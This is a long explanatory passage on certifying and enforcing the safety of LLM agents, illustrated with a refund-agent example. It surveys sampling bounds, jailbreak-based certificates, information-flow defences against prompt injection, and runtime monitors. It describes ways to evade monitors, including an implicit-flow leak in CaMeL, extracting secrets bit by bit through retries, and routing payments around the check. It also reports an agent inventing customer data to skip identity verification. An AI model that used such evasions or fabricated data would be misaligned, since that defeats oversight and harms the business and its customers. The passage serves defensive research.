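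For 3,000 clean trials, the exact bound is 0.0998 percent and the shortcut gives 0.1 percent. Within that bound, a company with a million calls a day could still have about 1,000 failures daily. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), which tests a program that translates English into a modelling language for engineers, reports 604 cases without a failure and a bound just under 0.5 percent. It adds that the bound does not apply to arbitrary inputs.

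If the test finds failures, the Clopper–Pearson method of 1934 gives the corresponding bound. This is the highest failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would still occur 5 percent of the time. One failure in 3,000 trials gives a bound of 0.16 percent, and two give 0.21 percent.

The 95 percent describes the procedure, so someone who follows it many times will publish a wrong bound at most 5 percent of the time, provided they don't report only the good results. If the shop tries 20 versions of its prompt that each fail on exactly one email in 1,000, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes a 3,000-email test. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which certifies a model running behind a guardrail, corrects for this by limiting the chance of even one false certificate across all the configurations tested.

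The trials also have to be independent. Running the model ten times on each of 300 emails doesn't give 3,000 independent trials. If the model always fails on a particular 0.5 percent of emails and never on the rest, a sample of 300 will contain none of the bad ones 22 percent of the time. The shop would then certify a 0.1 percent failure rate for a model that fails five times as often. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a similar finding from coding tests, where pooling repeated runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems.

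### Certificates for bias, conversations and tools

Several groups have used this arithmetic to build certification methods for language models. Most of the work is in defining what to sample from, since nobody has a list of all possible prompts.

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) start with sets of prompts that differ only in the gender or race they mention. In each trial, they put the same random prefix before every prompt in a set and use a bias detector to compare the replies. The prefix is a string of random tokens, a shuffled mixture of known jailbreaks (texts designed to bypass a model's safety training), or a jailbreak with numerical noise added inside the model. Each certificate uses 50 trials to bound the probability of unbiased replies with 95 percent confidence. Without a prefix, GPT-4's replies to unfinished sentences about professions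 were unbiased 99.8 percent of the time. With mixed jailbreaks, the average bounds were 80 and 96 percent for GPT-4, and 22 and 42 percent for Mistral-7B.

Fifty trials are too few to show that a model is good. Even if every response is unbiased, the confidence interval for the rate of unbiased responses is 93 to 100 percent, so a model that is never biased and one that is biased 7 percent of the time can receive the same certificate. Some models also scored well because they refused to answer.

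Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) computed certificates for conversations in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, using 68 scenarios in which a user wants help with chemical or biological weapons or with cybercrime. For each scenario, they had language models write related but milder questions, kept 100, and linked those with similar meanings. Some of their random conversations follow these links. Others pick questions freely and occasionally add a jailbreak, or adapt when the model refuses. Each certificate again used 50 trials, where a trial is a whole conversation and fails if GPT-4o, acting as judge, finds a catastrophic answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime with added jailbreaks, the median interval for the probability of a catastrophic answer was 72 to 94 percent. For Amazon's Nova Premier it was 0 to 7 percent, the lowest interval that 50 trials can give.

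Counting whole conversations avoids multiplying per-turn guarantees, which weakens the overall guarantee as a conversation gets longer. If each turn has at least a 99 percent chance of being safe, whatever came before, the guarantee for a 20-turn conversation is only $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 percent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives a tighter bound from regularities in how conversations develop, but the certificate also depends on those regularities holding.

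In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) study agents that choose a tool from a public registry, where anyone can publish an entry. A search program picks ten candidates from a pool of about 300, and the agent chooses one from their names and descriptions. In each of ten rounds, another language model writes five misleading entries based on the agent's previous choice. A trial succeeds only if the agent picks a suitable tool in all ten rounds. After 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the success rate was about 20 percent, both when fake tools carried labels such as "[official]" and when near-copies crowded out the real tool. Without the fake tools, the lower bounds for the four models tested were 69 to 75 percent.

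That comparison overstates the damage because one figure is for a single correct choice and the other is for ten in a row. After a single round with falsely labelled tools, the upper bound was 50 percent, still clearly below the result without those tools. None of the five defences tried raised the ten-round bound above 50 percent for either kind of attack.

### Rare failures

Showing that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring such a rate to within about a tenth of its value takes ten million trials. Their method needs fewer because failures cluster. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to get about 100,000 versions of each. On one problem, 82 percent of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Their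 program learns which values tend to cause failures, draws those values more often, and gives the results less weight to compensate. In the best case this needed 156 times fewer runs.

Calculating the weights requires knowing how probable each input is in normal use, which is easy for a template with blanks but very hard for customer emails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same weighting to responses, whose probabilities the model supplies, but tests it only on single questions and on models without a chain of thought.

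### When the inputs or the model change

Clustered failures also make certificates fragile. Suppose 1 percent of the shop's complaints are about bundles of several products, and the model fails only on these, getting the sum wrong and proposing too much in 9 percent of them. Its failure rate is 0.09 percent, within the certified 0.1 percent. If a Christmas promotion then raises bundles to 20 percent of complaints, the failure rate becomes 1.8 percent, twenty times what it was, although the model has not changed. The shop can catch this by regularly testing new mail, but only after the change has begun.

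An attacker is worse than a shift, because an attacker chooses emails instead of drawing them at random. If one strange phrase makes the model propose 5,000 euros, and it turns up in one ordinary email in a million, a test of 3,000 emails will almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who discovers it can use it in every message.

Wang and colleagues and Yeon and colleagues respond by including attackers in the distribution. This works better for establishing upper bounds on an agent's success rate than lower bounds. If an agent succeeds at most 20 percent of the time against one automated attacker, its success rate against the most effective attacker with the same powers can't exceed 20 percent. But an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time against that automated attacker may fail every time against a cleverer one. *CAGE* (2026) describes the first version of the tool-selection paper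 as giving lower bounds on accuracy. The current version gives upper bounds, which still hold against a stronger attacker. Theorists have also shown that testing a model from outside cannot always rule out hidden behaviour.

A certificate also no longer applies once the model or its settings change. When a vendor updates the model behind an online service, the shop's test results describe a model it no longer uses. Temperature changes matter too. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small Gemma model gave unsafe responses about 5.5 percent of the time at temperature 0, and the rate rose with every increase in temperature. The shop can cheaply repeat 3,000 calls after each change, provided the vendor announces its changes.

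### A checker that misses failures

All of these bounds are about failures that the checker detects. Whether a proposed amount is above 200 euros takes a single comparison, but suppose the shop also wants to know how often the agent's replies promise something its policy forbids, such as a free replacement on top of a refund. It uses a second language model as the checker. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the rate at which such a checker raises the alarm to the true failure rate:

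$$R_{\text{flagged}} = f + (h - f)\,R_{\text{true}}$$

Here $h$ is the hit rate, the share of bad replies that the checker flags, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of good replies that it flags. If there are no false alarms, the true rate is the flagged rate divided by $h$. Suppose the checker flags none of 3,000 replies, so the flagged rate is at most 0.1 percent. The bound on the true rate is then 0.14 percent if the checker misses 30 percent of bad replies, and 1 percent if it misses 90 percent.

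The shop also has to measure the checker's hit rate. If it collects 50 bad replies and the checker catches 35, the observed hit rate is 70 percent, but the shop can only say with 97.5 percent confidence that the true rate is at least 55 percent. At the same confidence, the 3,000 clean results put the flagged rate below 0.123 percent. Both bounds hold together with at least 95 percent confidence. Dividing the flagged-rate bound by the hit-rate bound gives an upper limit of 0.22 percent on the rate of bad replies, more than twice the original bound. This assumes that the 50 collected replies are about as hard to spot as the bad replies the model will produce.

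A checker that wrongly flags 1 percent of good replies will raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000 replies. That number varies by five or six from sample to sample, so one or two real failures wouldn't be noticeable in the total. Someone has to read the flagged replies to rule out the false alarms, but this doesn't catch the failures the checker missed. To avoid reading everything, Feng and colleagues have people label a small sample, estimate $h$ and $f$ from it, and set a stricter pass mark to allow for the uncertainty.

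The published certificates vary in how well their automated checkers agree with human judgement. The checker used by Yeon and colleagues agreed with people on 93 percent of 200 outcomes, and correcting the cases it had wrongly passed moved the two most important bounds by at most 5 percentage points. The bias detector that Chaudhary and colleagues used for the sentences about professions agreed with people in only 76 percent of cases, which is a weak basis for certifying that at least 93 percent of replies are unbiased.

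People also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran 90 prompts 100 times each. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1 percent of its responses, while a Gemma model almost never did. But Gemma failed to refuse in 14.1 percent, substantially more often than GPT-OSS. Which model looks more reliable depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure.

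### Whether to call it a guarantee

Chaudhary and colleagues call their certificates "formal guarantees", which is defensible. The binomial bound is a theorem that assumes nothing about how the model works, and it covers untested inputs from the same distribution. An ordinary benchmark score provides no such bound. *BEAVER* disagrees, arguing that sampling-based estimates "offer no sound guarantees" and seldom capture rare outputs. But its own figures for whole collections of prompts are also confidence intervals from random draws, so the disagreement is partly about the word "guarantee".

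In the refund agent example, the result is useful because it helps the shop plan. The shop can, for instance, hire enough clerks to handle the excessive proposals it should expect. This works if next year's mail resembles the sample, which is reasonable to expect for honest customers in a normal month.

The shop shouldn't call its model "guaranteed", because customers who send complaints have a financial interest in the answer. Someone who wants 5,000 euros can write as many emails as it takes, and the certificate doesn't limit how often that person will succeed. Most readers would expect "guaranteed" to cover this situation. The shop would do better to publish the rate, the confidence and the source of the emails, and to enforce the 200-euro limit in the harness. Sampling is more useful for properties that no simple rule can enforce, such as how often the agent offers a refund to a customer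 who only asked for a spare part.

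## Proofs about the program around the model

However often a fraudster makes the model propose 5,000 euros, the harness can refuse, and the shop can prove that it always will. The relevant part of the harness could be as short as this:

```
if order_id in orders and 0 < amount <= 200:
    pay(order_id, amount)
else:
    refuse()
```

Suppose this is the only place that calls `pay`. The call runs only after the test has succeeded, and nothing changes `amount` in between, so every payment is at most 200 euros. In the proof, the model is only an unknown source of two values, so the limit holds whether a careful model, a broken one or an attacker chose them. A real proof must also cover how the program turns text into a number, since "2.000" means two in British notation and two thousand in German notation.

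Security engineers call a program in this position a reference monitor, a term they trace to a 1972 report by James Anderson. The monitor stands between untrusted software and the things that software could damage. Every request from the software must pass through the monitor, and the software must be unable to alter the monitor.

### Restricting output to a grammar

The simplest symbolic bound applies while the model is still writing. A grammar is a set of rules for which texts are well formed, for instance that a proposal consists of the word "refund", an eight-digit order number and an amount. Before each draw, the sampling software works out which tokens could still lead to a well-formed text. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest. If $A_t$ is the set of permitted tokens at step $t$ and $h$ is the text so far, then

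$$p'(y_t \mid h) = \frac{p(y_t \mid h)}{\sum_{a \in A_t} p(a \mid h)} \quad \text{for } y_t \in A_t, \qquad p'(y_t \mid h) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Every completed response then fits the grammar, although a response that reaches the length limit may still break off halfway.

This guarantees only that the output has the right form, not that its content is correct. The same limit applies to the checks usually run on a tool call after the model has written it. According to *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, both OpenAI's function calling and the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, check that a call has the right field names, types and permitted values. A refund to the wrong customer can pass these checks. A grammar can restrict some content, for example by permitting only whole amounts from 1 to 200. It could also list the valid order numbers,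 but the shop would have to update the list after every sale.

A badly designed grammar can make the agent worse. Suppose that for a certain kind of email, the model would answer "ask a clerk" 97 percent of the time and propose a refund 3 percent of the time, but the designer forgot to include "ask a clerk" in the grammar. Rescaling then raises the probability of a refund from 3 percent to 100 percent, so the agent answers every such email with a correctly formatted refund proposal.

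### What a monitor can enforce

The proved rule limits only single payments, so it still permits a thousand payments of 199 euros. To cap the total for each order, the harness must keep state, a record of what it has already paid. The proof is then by induction. The total starts at zero, and each payment goes through only if the new total stays within the cap, so the cap holds after any number of payments.

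A harness that keeps state can fail in new ways. If two copies handle emails about the same order at once, both may read a total of zero, approve 150 euros each and together pay out 300. So the program has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. It should also record a payment before sending it. A crash between the two steps then leaves the customer waiting for the money, but if the program sent the payment first, a crash before recording it could lead to a second payment.

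A fraudster with many valid order numbers can still collect 200 euros on each, so the shop may also want a daily limit. With a limit of 5,000 euros, the shop can prove that it never loses more than that in a day, whatever the model does. But a fraudster could use up the limit early in the morning, leaving nothing for honest customers for the rest of the day.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses a similar rule, a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. Enforcing it requires one counter for every pair of recipient and day, and a clock that the agent can't set. Ray proves that if counters only go up, as they do in caps and quotas, an algorithm can determine whether a policy of this kind is trivial. With two counters that can also go down, no algorithm can do so for every policy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that most systems verify single actions, and that none reliably extends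 this to the safety of whole tasks at scale.

A monitor can't enforce some rules, however much memory it has. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that can be broken only at a definite moment and beyond repair. One example is "Never pay more than 5,000 euros in a day." The rule "Every valid complaint eventually gets a refund" isn't a safety property, because a refund that hasn't arrived by Friday may arrive on Monday. The monitor can therefore never establish that the agent has broken the rule, and stopping the agent would only make the refund less likely. In Schneider's own example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

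With a 14-day deadline, the requirement is a safety property, because any violation is certain on day 15. The monitor still can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the agent is stopped. Schneider makes this point about waiting times for a shared resource. The shop needs a program that takes action itself, such as one that hands every open complaint to a clerk on day 13.

A monitor that blocks everything never breaks a safety property, so Ray also requires it to leave compliant runs unchanged. Under this condition, a gate that decides before each irreversible action can enforce exactly those safety properties that its memory can track, given the yes-or-no facts available to it. It can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate can't recall the money after allowing a payment, and blocking the payment may change a run in which the confirmation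 would have followed. The shop can get most of what it wants by requiring a confirmation email before each payment.

Because of the condition about available facts, the shop can't prove that it refunds only deserving customers. The harness can't look up whether the kettle arrived broken. If the shop had a second language model judge each case, it could prove only that no payment goes out without that model's approval. Ray shows that an error rate measured on ordinary requests doesn't by itself carry over to requests that an attacker has reworded to mislead the judge.

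### Tracking where data came from

A monitor with memory can enforce a rule such as "pay only if a damage report for the same order arrived within the last 14 days". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) writes such rules in a logic that can express the order, timing and data of events. It also points out that the rules rely on records an attacker may be able to write to. A fraudster could email a forged damage report, for example, so the harness needs to track where each piece of data came from.

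Information-flow control does this with labels. Each value carries a label for its source, the result of a computation inherits the labels of all its inputs, and sensitive operations reject values with the wrong label. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may upload a harmless status report but not a company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. A rule that checks only the command can't distinguish the two uploads. Tether copies the "sensitive" label along with the data, even if the data passes through several temporary files, so it allows the first upload and blocks the second.

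If a script reads file A and then writes file B, Tether treats this as a flow of data from A to B, even if the script wrote something unrelated. Schneider's analysis shows why a monitor has to be this conservative. Whether information flowed depends on what would have happened if the data had been different, but a monitor observes only the run that took place. It can only enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless runs.

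For language models, labels are mainly used against prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in data that it should only have read. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which splits the work between two models. According to *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a privileged model writes a program for the task without reading any untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data, but it can only return values and can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks them before sensitive calls. In the refund agent, the privileged model would write "extract the order number from the email, look up the price, pay it". An email that demands 5,000 euros could corrupt the order number, but it couldn't add a step to the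 program.

CaMeL's authors did not prove that its label tracking is sound, and Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to leak. One uses a trick that security researchers have known since the 1970s. In outline, the program is:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("rich!")
```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and the interpreter labels it secret. The program then skips the next assignment, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label, and the program sends the email. If the balance is low, it sends no email. Whoever controls the mailbox learns whether the balance is high or low, although CaMeL would have blocked an email that depended directly on the balance.

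The other leak is outside the interpreter. When CaMeL's policy blocks a program, the system tries again using an ordinary Python loop that doesn't track labels. Whether a run gets blocked can depend on one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can influence repeated attempts could extract the secret one bit at a time.

### The LLMbda theorem

To rule out such leaks, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language in which the whole agent is a program, including its calls to the model and any code the model generates. The conversation with the model has a label too, and each response inherits it. Once the model has read a customer's email, everything it writes in that conversation counts as untrusted. The program can keep the untrusted label off its main conversation by having the model read the email in a separate conversation, then discarding that conversation.

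The central theorem is a form of noninterference. If the inputs to two runs differ only in data that an observer isn't allowed to see, the results visible to that observer don't depend on the difference, except that one run may finish where the other doesn't. The theorem applies to tampering when the observer is allowed to see only trusted values. In that case, changing the email can't change any value labelled trusted, though it can make the run stop.

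Because the model's responses are random, the theorem compares probabilities. Let $\mu(r)$ and $\nu(r)$ be the probabilities of a visible result $r$ in the two cases. They can add up to less than one, because some runs never finish or stop at a policy check. The theorem guarantees that some $\omega$ exists with

$$\mu(r) \le \omega(r) \ \text{ and } \ \nu(r) \le \omega(r) \ \text{ for every } r, \qquad \sum_r \omega(r) \le 1$$

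Suppose the visible result is the amount paid. With an honest email, the agent pays 60 euros in 90 percent of runs and otherwise stops. With a malicious email, it pays 60 euros in only 70 percent. The theorem allows this, since $\omega$ can give 60 euros a probability of 0.9. But the theorem rules out a malicious email that leads to a payment of 200 euros in 30 percent of runs, because the probabilities in $\omega$ would add up to at least 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, which is more than 1. If every run finishes, the two distributions must be identical. The guarantee weakens as more runs stop. If the honest email led to 60 euros in only 60 percent of runs and the malicious one to 200 euros in 30 percent, the total would be 0.9 and the theorem would permit the difference.

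Lean has checked the proof, and a further theorem connects it to the interpreter that actually runs the agent. The proof assumes nothing about what the model writes, but the guarantee for a real agent still depends on several conditions:

- The developer has labelled every data source correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.
- All tools and data sources are part of the program. Garby and colleagues name this as a limitation, because real tools are outside it.
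- The attacker doesn't gain much from observing whether runs finish.
- Each response depends only on the conversation so far and is a fresh draw from a fixed distribution. A vendor whose service let one customer's conversation affect another's would violate this.
- Lean's proof checker and its three standard axioms are sound, and the unproved code that sends requests to the model works.

Strict labels would also make the refund agent useless. The customer supplies the order number, so the price that the agent looks up with it counts as untrusted, and a payment tool that accepts only trusted amounts would reject every refund. LLMbda therefore has an `endorse` command that relabels a value as trusted. The shop could endorse an order number after checking that it belongs to the sender's account, so an attacker could choose only among their own orders. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted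 data can never cause secret data to leak, but it can't show that the endorsement was wise. In both attacks that succeeded in Garby and colleagues' tests, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed those contents, so the payment complied with the policy.

### Verifying agent skills

LLMbda requires developers to write their agents in a new language. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* starts from skills that already exist. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts for a task, and its manifest declares which abilities it uses, such as network access or reading files. The goal is to prove that the agent never uses an undeclared ability. The model itself remains unproved, and three layers of checks surround it:

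1. A static analyser reads each script and computes a set that includes every effect the script could have. If it finds a construct that it can't analyse, such as code that runs other code, it assumes that any effect is possible.
2. The function that carries out the model's tool calls has a type that admits only calls to declared abilities. If the program passes the type check, no undeclared call can reach a tool through this function.
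3. A solver searches all sessions up to a certain length, such as 100 calls, for a change to the outside world without a matching approved entry in the log.

In the worked example, a skill fetches web pages and summarises them. The analyser detects that the skill's script also writes to a cache folder, which the manifest did not list.

The theorem that combines the layers is slightly too strong. Its definition of containment counts even the requests that the harness refuses, but nothing can prevent a model from requesting an undeclared ability. The layers can at most establish that no undeclared ability takes effect, which is what matters in practice. Some harms involve no undeclared ability, such as when the agent reveals a secret in an ordinary message to the user or an operator approves a call under pressure.

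The released code is weaker than the methods it implements. It searches scripts for text patterns instead of running a sound analyser, so a script that assembles the name of a dangerous function from pieces might escape detection. It also replaces the solver with a program that tries every sequence of calls. For the web-page skill, with three declared abilities and a fourth symbol for everything else, there are $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, sequences of 100 calls, so this program could only check much shorter sessions. An operator who relies on the soundness theorems should first check that the tools the theorems assume are in place.

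### Rules for what an agent may conclude

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies the same approach to the conclusions of agents that check records against an organisation's requirements. Before the agent receives any evidence, PRIME fixes which combinations of checks are sufficient for each conclusion. A separate program, the runtime, records the result of every check and rejects any conclusion that the recorded results don't support. The runtime also writes the final report from fixed templates, because text written freely by a model could overstate what the checks had established.

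The shop could use this to replace "deserving" with conditions that can be checked. It might accept a complaint if the order exists and either the courier recorded damage or a clerk confirmed it from a photo. If the courier recorded nothing, the agent can't accept the complaint yet, but PRIME directs the agent to the photo.

Khosravi and Huo prove that whatever the agent does, the user sees only conclusions that the rules and recorded results authorise. They add that "Authorization is not truth" and show where the remaining errors come from:

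$$\Pr(\text{user sees a wrong conclusion}) \le \Pr(\text{rules are wrong}) + \Pr(\text{a recorded result is wrong})$$

If the shop's rules are wrong for 1 percent of complaints and its records are wrong for 2 percent, at most 3 percent of complaints end in a wrong conclusion. The shop has to measure those two percentages, for example by investigating a random sample of complaints, because the proof can't establish them.

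Unlike a monitor that only stops a run, PRIME can also guarantee some progress. If the agent gives up early, the runtime carries out the remaining checks itself. Khosravi and Huo prove that the runtime then reaches the strongest conclusion the evidence supports, provided the rules are correct, the checks are exact, the runtime can locate the evidence, and the budget covers all the checks it may need.

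### The trusted base

Even the proof of the 200-euro limit depends on parts of the shop's system that nobody has proved:

- *The supporting software.* The compiler, the operating system and the proof checker have to work. Sistla and colleagues list these for Tether, along with the software that traces system calls, isolates files and intercepts network traffic.
- *The payment service.* It has to read 200 as euros and pay once, even if the harness repeats a request after a lost connection.
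- *The records.* A false entry in the order database can make a fraudulent refund valid, and a wrong clock can reset a daily limit too early.
- *Isolation.* If the agent can edit the file that contains the limit or the running totals, it can raise the one or erase the other.

The most important assumption is that every payment goes through the check. The proof covers only calls to `pay` in the harness, so it remains valid even if the agent can bypass the check by paying through a browser logged in to the shop's bank. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that forbids sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, someone has to identify every way of sending a message, including obscure ones inside the system.

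Tools that run arbitrary commands make this especially hard, because a single script can read files, open network connections and start other programs. Tether therefore checks what a command does rather than relying on its text. It runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. But it can't follow data through a database or a program already running in the background, so it has to block access to these or leave it unprotected.

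A narrower design for the refund agent is easier to defend. The shop can give the payment key only to the harness and give the agent no general-purpose tools. It also has to decide how to handle the agent's emails, because an agent that can write freely to customers can promise one of them 5,000 euros without calling `pay`.

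## Experiments on checks that run while the system works

The shop has to measure whether the 200-euro limit addresses the harm it is worried about, and how many customers still get their refunds once the harness starts blocking actions, because a proof that the harness enforces the limit doesn't establish either. So far, there are only a few small experiments to guide those measurements.

### How good the evidence is

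*Toward Safe LLM Agents* is a systematic review, so Dantas, Nowroozi and two colleagues fixed their search terms and selection rules before they started looking. In May 2026, they searched six databases for work on specifying, verifying or enforcing what language-model agents do. They found 71 papers, dropped 24 after reading the title and abstract and 9 after reading the full text, and kept 38. Fifteen of these are preprints that no journal or conference had reviewed.

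One person selected the original 38 papers. In September, three of the four reviewers repeated the search and sorted the 37 papers it returned, agreeing unanimously on 32. But the repeated search found only 13 of the original 38, and all three reviewers would now reject three of those 13. They also agreed that the review should have included 11 other papers, ten of which already existed in May. The 38 papers are a sample of the field, and other reviewers could easily have chosen a different one.

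Dantas and colleagues rated the main findings with GRADE, a method from medicine for judging how close a reported figure is likely to be to the truth. Each claim starts at "high" and loses a level for each of these problems: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions far from real use, and too little data. Seven of the nine claims lost three levels and ended at "very low", which means the true figure is likely to be substantially different. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting. Starting at "high" is lenient, because the GRADE guidelines start observational studies at "low".

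The other two claims, neither of which is about whether enforcement works, were rated "moderate". The first is that none of 16 agents scored above 60 percent on a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases. The second is that language models write grammatically valid temporal logic formulas more than 90 percent of the time.

### Translating rules into a formal language

A program can only enforce rules written in a formal language, and most organisations write theirs in ordinary prose. A language model can translate the prose into a formal language. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the translation means the same as the original.

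The experiment used the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A problem in PDDL lists objects, a starting situation and a goal, and a conventional planning program then works out the steps. The test material has 145,918 pairs, each containing an English description and its correct PDDL version. All come from three toy worlds in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. Some descriptions spell out every fact. Others only summarise, for example by asking the robot to turn each stack of blocks upside down.

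The same goal can be written in many ways, so comparing texts isn't enough. If there are only two blocks and the goal puts block 1 on block 2, then block 2 must be on the table, even if the goal doesn't state it. Zuo and colleagues' program adds all such implied facts to both versions, turns each into a graph of objects and relations, and looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the graphs identical. They proved that this test accepts a translation exactly when it describes an equivalent problem.

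OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no training for the task, produced PDDL that a program could read in 96.1 percent of cases and a planner could solve in 94.4 percent, but it described the right problem in only 24.8 percent. About three quarters of its solvable problems were therefore the wrong ones, and a planner would have returned a valid plan for each. Google's Gemma 2 27B had the best result, describing the right problem in 34.2 percent of cases after extra training on translations into PDDL.

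Dantas and colleagues present these two figures as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for the whole field. But the models date from 2024, and many of the models' errors had the same cause.

Zuo and colleagues found that the models kept declaring types for the objects, although these versions of the toy worlds have none. Scores rose considerably when the comparison ignored those declarations. The tasks were also planning problems, not safety rules. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often a current model would mistranslate the shop's refund policy.

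Whatever the exact percentage, a tool can accept a translated policy that doesn't mean what its author meant. If a translation of the shop's policy dropped the words "per order", the harness could provably comply with the translation and still allow repeated refunds.

### Monitors that block, steer or warn

Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature form of enforcement and summarise several systems. In one of these, AgentSpec, developers write rules in a small special-purpose language, and the system blocks, logs or redirects any action that triggers a rule. AgentSpec prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions in tests with embodied agents, with an overhead of milliseconds per rule.

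Agent-C acts earlier, while the model is still writing a tool call. A solver checks the unfinished call against rules about the order of actions, such as "log in before reading account data", and excludes tokens that would break them. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 percent. The share of tasks it completed also rose, from 66.1 to 70.6 percent, because the agent made a permitted call instead of having its call refused.

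The claim that such monitors reach 100 percent compliance in closed settings is among the seven claims with the lowest rating. A gate that stops every violation of a rule guarantees full compliance with that rule, so the figure is unsurprising if the software works. But the experiments can't show whether another business's rules would cover the harms that matter there.

ProbGuard relies on probabilities instead of fixed rules for single actions. It uses records of earlier runs to map the situations an agent can be in and the probability of moving from each to the next. During a new run, it uses this map to estimate the chance of reaching an unsafe situation and raises a warning if that chance is too high. In one study with household agents, this reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65 percent while the agents completed about 80 percent of their tasks. Like the certificates from sampling, the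 method assumes that future runs will resemble past ones.

Little is known about how much these monitors slow an agent down. Of the six systems that Dantas and colleagues compared on this point, only AgentSpec has a reported figure in milliseconds, and none of the 38 papers reports the effect on total task time.

### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

A monitor's block rate is the share of forbidden proposals that it stops. The shop also needs to know how many complaints the agent resolves properly, which the safe success rate measures:

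$$\text{safe success rate} = \frac{\text{tasks completed correctly and without any violation}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

Suppose the refund agent must confirm each customer's identity before paying, and it receives 100 complaints. In 10, it never proposes anything forbidden, and it resolves 4 of these correctly. In the other 90, it makes 200 forbidden proposals, and the monitor blocks 188 of them. The 12 that get through belong to 12 different complaints, and in each the agent pays the correct refund without checking the customer's identity. In the remaining 78 complaints, the agent keeps repeating the blocked proposal until it runs out of turns.

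| Outcome | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Correct refund, no violation | 4 |
| Correct refund, identity not checked | 12 |
| No refund | 84 |

The block rate is 94 percent and the safe success rate is 4 percent. Even a perfect monitor would leave the safe success rate at 4 percent, because it would turn the 12 improper refunds into failures. The rate will rise only if the agent learns to ask for identification after a block.

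Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) reported real figures of this kind in *The Verifier Tax*. They used τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, where a language model plays the customer. They tested two open models, gpt-oss-20b and the smaller GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements. In the first, the agent acts directly. In the second, the same model also acts as a planner and as a verifier that can reject an action before it takes effect. In the third, the verifier's prompt also contains the company's safety rules. Three runs per task gave a total of 2,970 conversations.

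The verifier is a prompted language model, not a formal rule. After three rejections in one turn, the next step goes ahead anyway, though this happened in only 28 conversations. A separate program then searched the records for three kinds of violation: acting before checking identity, acting without the customer's confirmation, and using made-up data, such as an invented customer number.

The table compares the agent acting alone with the agent whose verifier had the safety rules. All figures are percentages of tasks.

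| Model and domain | Completed, alone | Completed, with verifier | Safely completed, alone | Safely completed, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, retail | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

The widely quoted figure of 94 percent is the interception rate for gpt-oss-20b in retail. Safe success was close to zero without a verifier and equal or slightly higher with one, so the table doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' summary of the study as showing that enforcement reduces safe success. Task completion fell by at most 3.4 percentage points with the verifier. The agents were more expensive to run with it because they used between 2.0 and 2.8 times as many tokens.

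Dantas and colleagues also attribute the low safe success to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes. But the main violation was also common in agents that were not blocked. In one retail conversation without a verifier, the customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this and opened an account. Across all three arrangements, gpt-oss-20b used made-up data in 93.7 percent of its retail conversations.

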